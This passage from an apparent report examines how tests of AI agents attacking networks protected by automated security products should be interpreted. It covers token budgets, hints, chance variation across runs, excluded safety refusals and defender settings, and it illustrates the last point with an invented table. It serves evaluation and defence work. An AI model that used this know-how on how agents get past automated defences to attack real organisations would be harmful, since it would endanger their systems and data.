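An agent may fail even if the defending product did nothing. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. According to AISI, the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the result doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. Similarly, if an agent fails before it reaches the defending product, the failure provides no evidence about that product.

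Faults in the test can also stop an agent, as leftover alerts did in some of Prinos and Brush's early runs. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons in 12 attempts, which Liu and colleagues left out of its score. That makes sense for measuring skill, but a reader who wants to know what the public version of the model would do for an attacker needs to count the refusals.

A small token budget is another common cause of failure. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI observed no plateau. A failure at 10 million tokens is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do with 100 million. However, these ranges had no active defenders. Against a product that isolates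 machines, more attempts also produce more alerts, so a larger budget might help less.

Better instructions can also help. Concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's score in the ranges built by Liu and colleagues, but the hints included facts about the network's weaknesses that a real intruder would have to discover, so poor prompting in the original test doesn't explain all of the increase. The researchers also gave PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing, some tasks that every other system had failed. With the same prompt and budget, it failed them too. An agent's failure can therefore reflect a real limit on its ability, even if a tester can always imagine a better prompt.

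Because results vary by chance, a single attempt would have missed some of what GPT-5.5 could do. The model completed 31.7% of the tasks on an average attempt and 43.9% at least once in three attempts. These percentages fit a total of 41 tasks, which is fewer than the number of machines, with 13 and 18 tasks completed. In one attempt, the model failed to take over a machine that it took over in another.

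Even ten failed runs in a row don't show that an agent can't beat a product, because an agent that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An attacker who made ten independent attempts with that agent would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts may not be independent, because a company that contains the first one may look harder for the next.

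One lucky block could also end a run that the agent would usually have won. Testers can check for this by comparing where the runs stopped. If the product isolated the laptop soon after the same early step in all ten runs, they have good evidence that it stops this agent there. If only one run ended that way and the others ended because the agent ran out of tokens, they have learned little about containment. The network's other protections can also stop the agent, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspected in their military scenario, so testers need runs with the automation off before they credit the product.

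It can be misleading to treat a model's failure in one test as the limit of its ability, as results for GPT-6 Astra show. Irregular concluded that the capabilities it had observed in the model did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The same model then solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range. The two results can both be correct, because Irregular may have meant something stricter by "hardened" and may have allowed less time than AISI did. But a company that had concluded from the earlier result that any hardened network was safe from the model would have been wrong within months.

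### Is automation alone a fair opponent?

One argument for testing without analysts is that many organisations have little besides automated response at night. A firm whose security staff work from 9:00 to 17:30 on weekdays has somebody on duty for 42.5 of the week's 168 hours, or about a quarter, and an attacker can choose to act during the rest.

A joint statement by the FCA (the UK's financial regulator), the Bank of England and the Treasury also tells firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks. Ferguson, of Forescout, argues in Professional Security that security teams working at human speed will struggle against such attacks. Forescout sells security technology, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the authorities do not. If companies follow this advice, software will make up a growing part of the defence that an attacker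 meets first.

The objection to a test without human defenders is that it measures the product. The same agent gets a different score if someone changes the threshold or the licence, or if the vendor releases an update. An agent that succeeds has shown it can beat a fixed set of responses, but the hardest part of attacking a well-run company may be dealing with human defenders while each side learns about the other.

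The objection that human defenders are missing is correct, but the result would still depend on the defender if people replaced the software. A test against a SOC would measure how one team performed on one night, which depends partly on how rested its members were. A test should therefore be judged by whether its defender resembles the one in the claim. Automation alone is a fair opponent if the claim is that an agent could break into a small firm at the weekend, and adding a skilled team would make that test worse. A claim that the agent could beat a bank's SOC needs a test against a comparable SOC.

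The number of organisations in the first group is uncertain. Some firms with no night shift pay an outside company to watch their alerts, so they would look unstaffed in a count of their own employees.

### One test result and many organisations

Even among organisations that rely on automation alone, the result for one setting can be a poor estimate of the risk to all of them. Suppose an agent's success rate depends on which of three settings it meets. These numbers are invented:

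| Setting | Share of organisations | Agent's success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert-only | 50% | 90% | 0.50 × 0.90 = 45% |
| Default | 30% | 40% | 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% |
| Tightened | 20% | 10% | 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% |
| All organisations | 100% | | 59% |

A test at the default setting would give the agent a success rate of 40%, understating its 59% average across all organisations by 19 percentage points. That 40% is also less than half the agent's rate at alert-only organisations and four times its rate at those with tightened settings.

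The average depends heavily on the share of organisations using each setting. If 20% used alert-only settings, 60% the default and 20% tightened settings, the average would fall to 44%, close to the default result. If the shares were unknown, it could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Surveys of deployed settings are scarce, so real testers are often closer to not knowing the shares than to having the figures in the table. They should therefore publish the three rates separately so that each organisation can find the rate for its own settings.

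The average also holds only if the agent attacks organisations at random. Out of the 100 organisations in the table, it would succeed at 59, of which 45 would be alert-only. An attacker who could identify the alert-only organisations in advance would succeed in 90% of its attacks. A company that moved from alert-only to the default would cut the agent's chance of success against it from 90% to 40%, regardless of what other organisations did.

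The success rates are uncertain too. If each came from ten runs, the agent would have succeeded nine times against alert-only (exact 95% interval about 56% to 99.7%), four times against the default (12% to 74%) and once against tightened settings (0.3% to 45%). With the shares fixed at 50%, 30% and 20%, the average would be about 31% if all three true rates were at the bottom of their intervals and about 81% if all were at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. But the 19-point gap between the average and the default result could easily arise by chance with ten runs per setting.
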